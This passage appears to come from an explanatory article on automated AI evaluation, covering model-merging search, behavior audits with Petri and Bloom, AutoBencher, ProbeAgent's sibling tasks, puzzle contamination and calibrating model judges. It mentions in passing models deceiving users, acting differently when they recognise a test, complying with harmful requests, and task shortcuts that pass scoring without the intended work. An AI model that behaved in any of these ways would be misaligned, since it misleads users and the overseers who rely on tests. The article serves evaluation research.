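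$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$$

A group can therefore have high coverage with little knowledge. On average over four model families, groups of eight merged models covered 10.2 percentage points more than a single larger model, but each group had eight attempts at each question and the larger model had one. The groups covered only 2.0 points more than the original general-purpose model did with eight attempts. When the groups had to choose one final answer, they scored about a quarter of a point lower than the larger model.

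These results show that merging can produce useful combinations of skills, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the seed models and the fixed scientist model limit what the system can find. The system also discards tasks that no current model can solve. This removes many faulty tasks, but also some that a larger model might suddenly be able to do.

### Testing what a model does instead of what it can do

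Automated searches can also look for behavior. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model holds long conversations with the tested model in invented situations, and another model grades the transcripts for problems such as deception. Anthropic's Bloom starts from a description of one behavior, writes many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears.

A tester can check whether a model is able to deceive someone by asking it to write a convincing lie, but checking whether it deceives users requires measuring how often it lies without being asked to. Strong elicitation is useful in the first test but could spoil the second, because pushing the model to lie changes the behavior being measured. The second test also needs realistic situations, since a model may act differently if it recognizes a test.

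A zero therefore means something different in the two kinds of test. If a model never lies in 1,000 ordinary customer-service conversations, that is good evidence about how it behaves in such conversations, but almost no evidence that it can't lie.

One version of AutoBencher tests behavior by searching for types of harmful request that models fail to refuse. On average, the models complied with 38 percent of the requests it found. A model that refuses such a request may still know the answer, so the refusal rate doesn't measure its knowledge.

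Failures can also come from behavior rather than a lack of ability. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that calculates a total correctly but stops before saving the report. The missing file is not good evidence that the agent can't save files. The agent may tend to stop too early, or something about this one task may have caused the mistake.

ProbeAgent tests such explanations by writing "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change the setting. In this example, a sibling might ask the agent to query a database and save the result in a different format. If the agent again stops before saving, the explanation becomes more likely.

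Most explanations did not do well in this test. Of the 119 that reached it, 25 had fewer than three siblings, too few to judge. The failure did not recur in any sibling for 48 of the other 94, and it recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings for only 20. Many explanations that seemed convincing after one failure therefore did not apply beyond the original task. The same could easily be true of abilities that a search reports after one or two successes.

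### Checking a discovered ability

Lu and colleagues highlight GPT-4o's success on a long logic puzzle, in which it had to work out who lives in each of five houses, what they drink and which pets they own. They describe the puzzle as a new variation on Einstein's riddle, with 17 clues, and say they could not find it online.

The version in the paper's appendix is the 15-clue zebra puzzle that *Life International* published in 1962. The names, drinks, pets and cigarette brands are the same, so GPT-4o could have remembered that the Norwegian drinks water and the Japanese man owns the zebra. Another highlighted success is the three-by-three magic square, which appears in many books and has only one solution apart from rotations and reflections. GPT-4o could have remembered that solution too, so neither result is good evidence of reasoning.

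This problem, called contamination, is a particular risk when models write the tests. If the same model is both scientist and subject, its task and its answer may come from the same page of its training data. Even two different models were probably trained on many of the same pages.

A tester should therefore search the training data for the task. If the data is public, the tester can look for exact phrases, the answer, and distinctive combinations of words. If it is secret, outsiders have to search the web instead. A web search can find a source like the zebra puzzle, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the task is new, because the training data may contain a paraphrase or a page that is no longer online.

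Fresh items give better evidence. For logic puzzles, a program can choose a random arrangement of people and houses, write clues for it, and check that only one solution fits. Changing the names in the zebra puzzle is not enough, since the model could still remember the pattern of the solution. The chance level for such puzzles is low. If a puzzle asks who drinks water and who owns the zebra, and each question has five possible answers, a model that guesses each answer independently will get both right 4 percent of the time.

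The tester also has to make sure the scoring works. ProbeAgent checks that a correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails, but these checks miss many faults. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, they rejected 349 versions. A reviewing model then rejected another 638 that had passed. The most common problem was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work.

When a model judges the answers, people should score a random sample without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include answers that the judge failed as well as ones that it passed. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers. If people accept 80 percent of a sample of the passes and 20 percent of a sample of the fails, the best estimate of the true number of correct answers is

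$$900 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.2 = 740$$

The estimated score is then 74 percent instead of 90. For specialized tasks, human scorers need to know the subject and have enough time to check the answer.

A model from another developer can judge or review the work, and may notice mistakes that the first model missed. A second model can also attempt the tasks, which can show whether they distinguish between models. Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B all 1,330 tasks that GPT-4o had written for itself. Llama did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks with several steps, but the gap was smaller in creative writing. A small gap could mean that both models write well, or that the judge passes almost any story.

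This comparison can't show that an ability emerged with scale, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B come from different families. Results from separate searches can't show it either, because each search adapts to the model it tests. Huang and colleagues make this point about their own failure counts, and they compared agents directly by running them on the same tasks. Each agent had 18 trials, and failure rates ranged from 22 to 94 percent. But the 95 percent interval for the lowest rate runs from about 9 to 45 percent, and the team had chosen the tasks because they separated the agents well.

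To turn a discovery into a fixed test, the tester writes many new items and keeps some private so that later models can't learn them from the web. The tester then runs the test on every size in a model family to see whether the discovered ability is a candidate for emergence.
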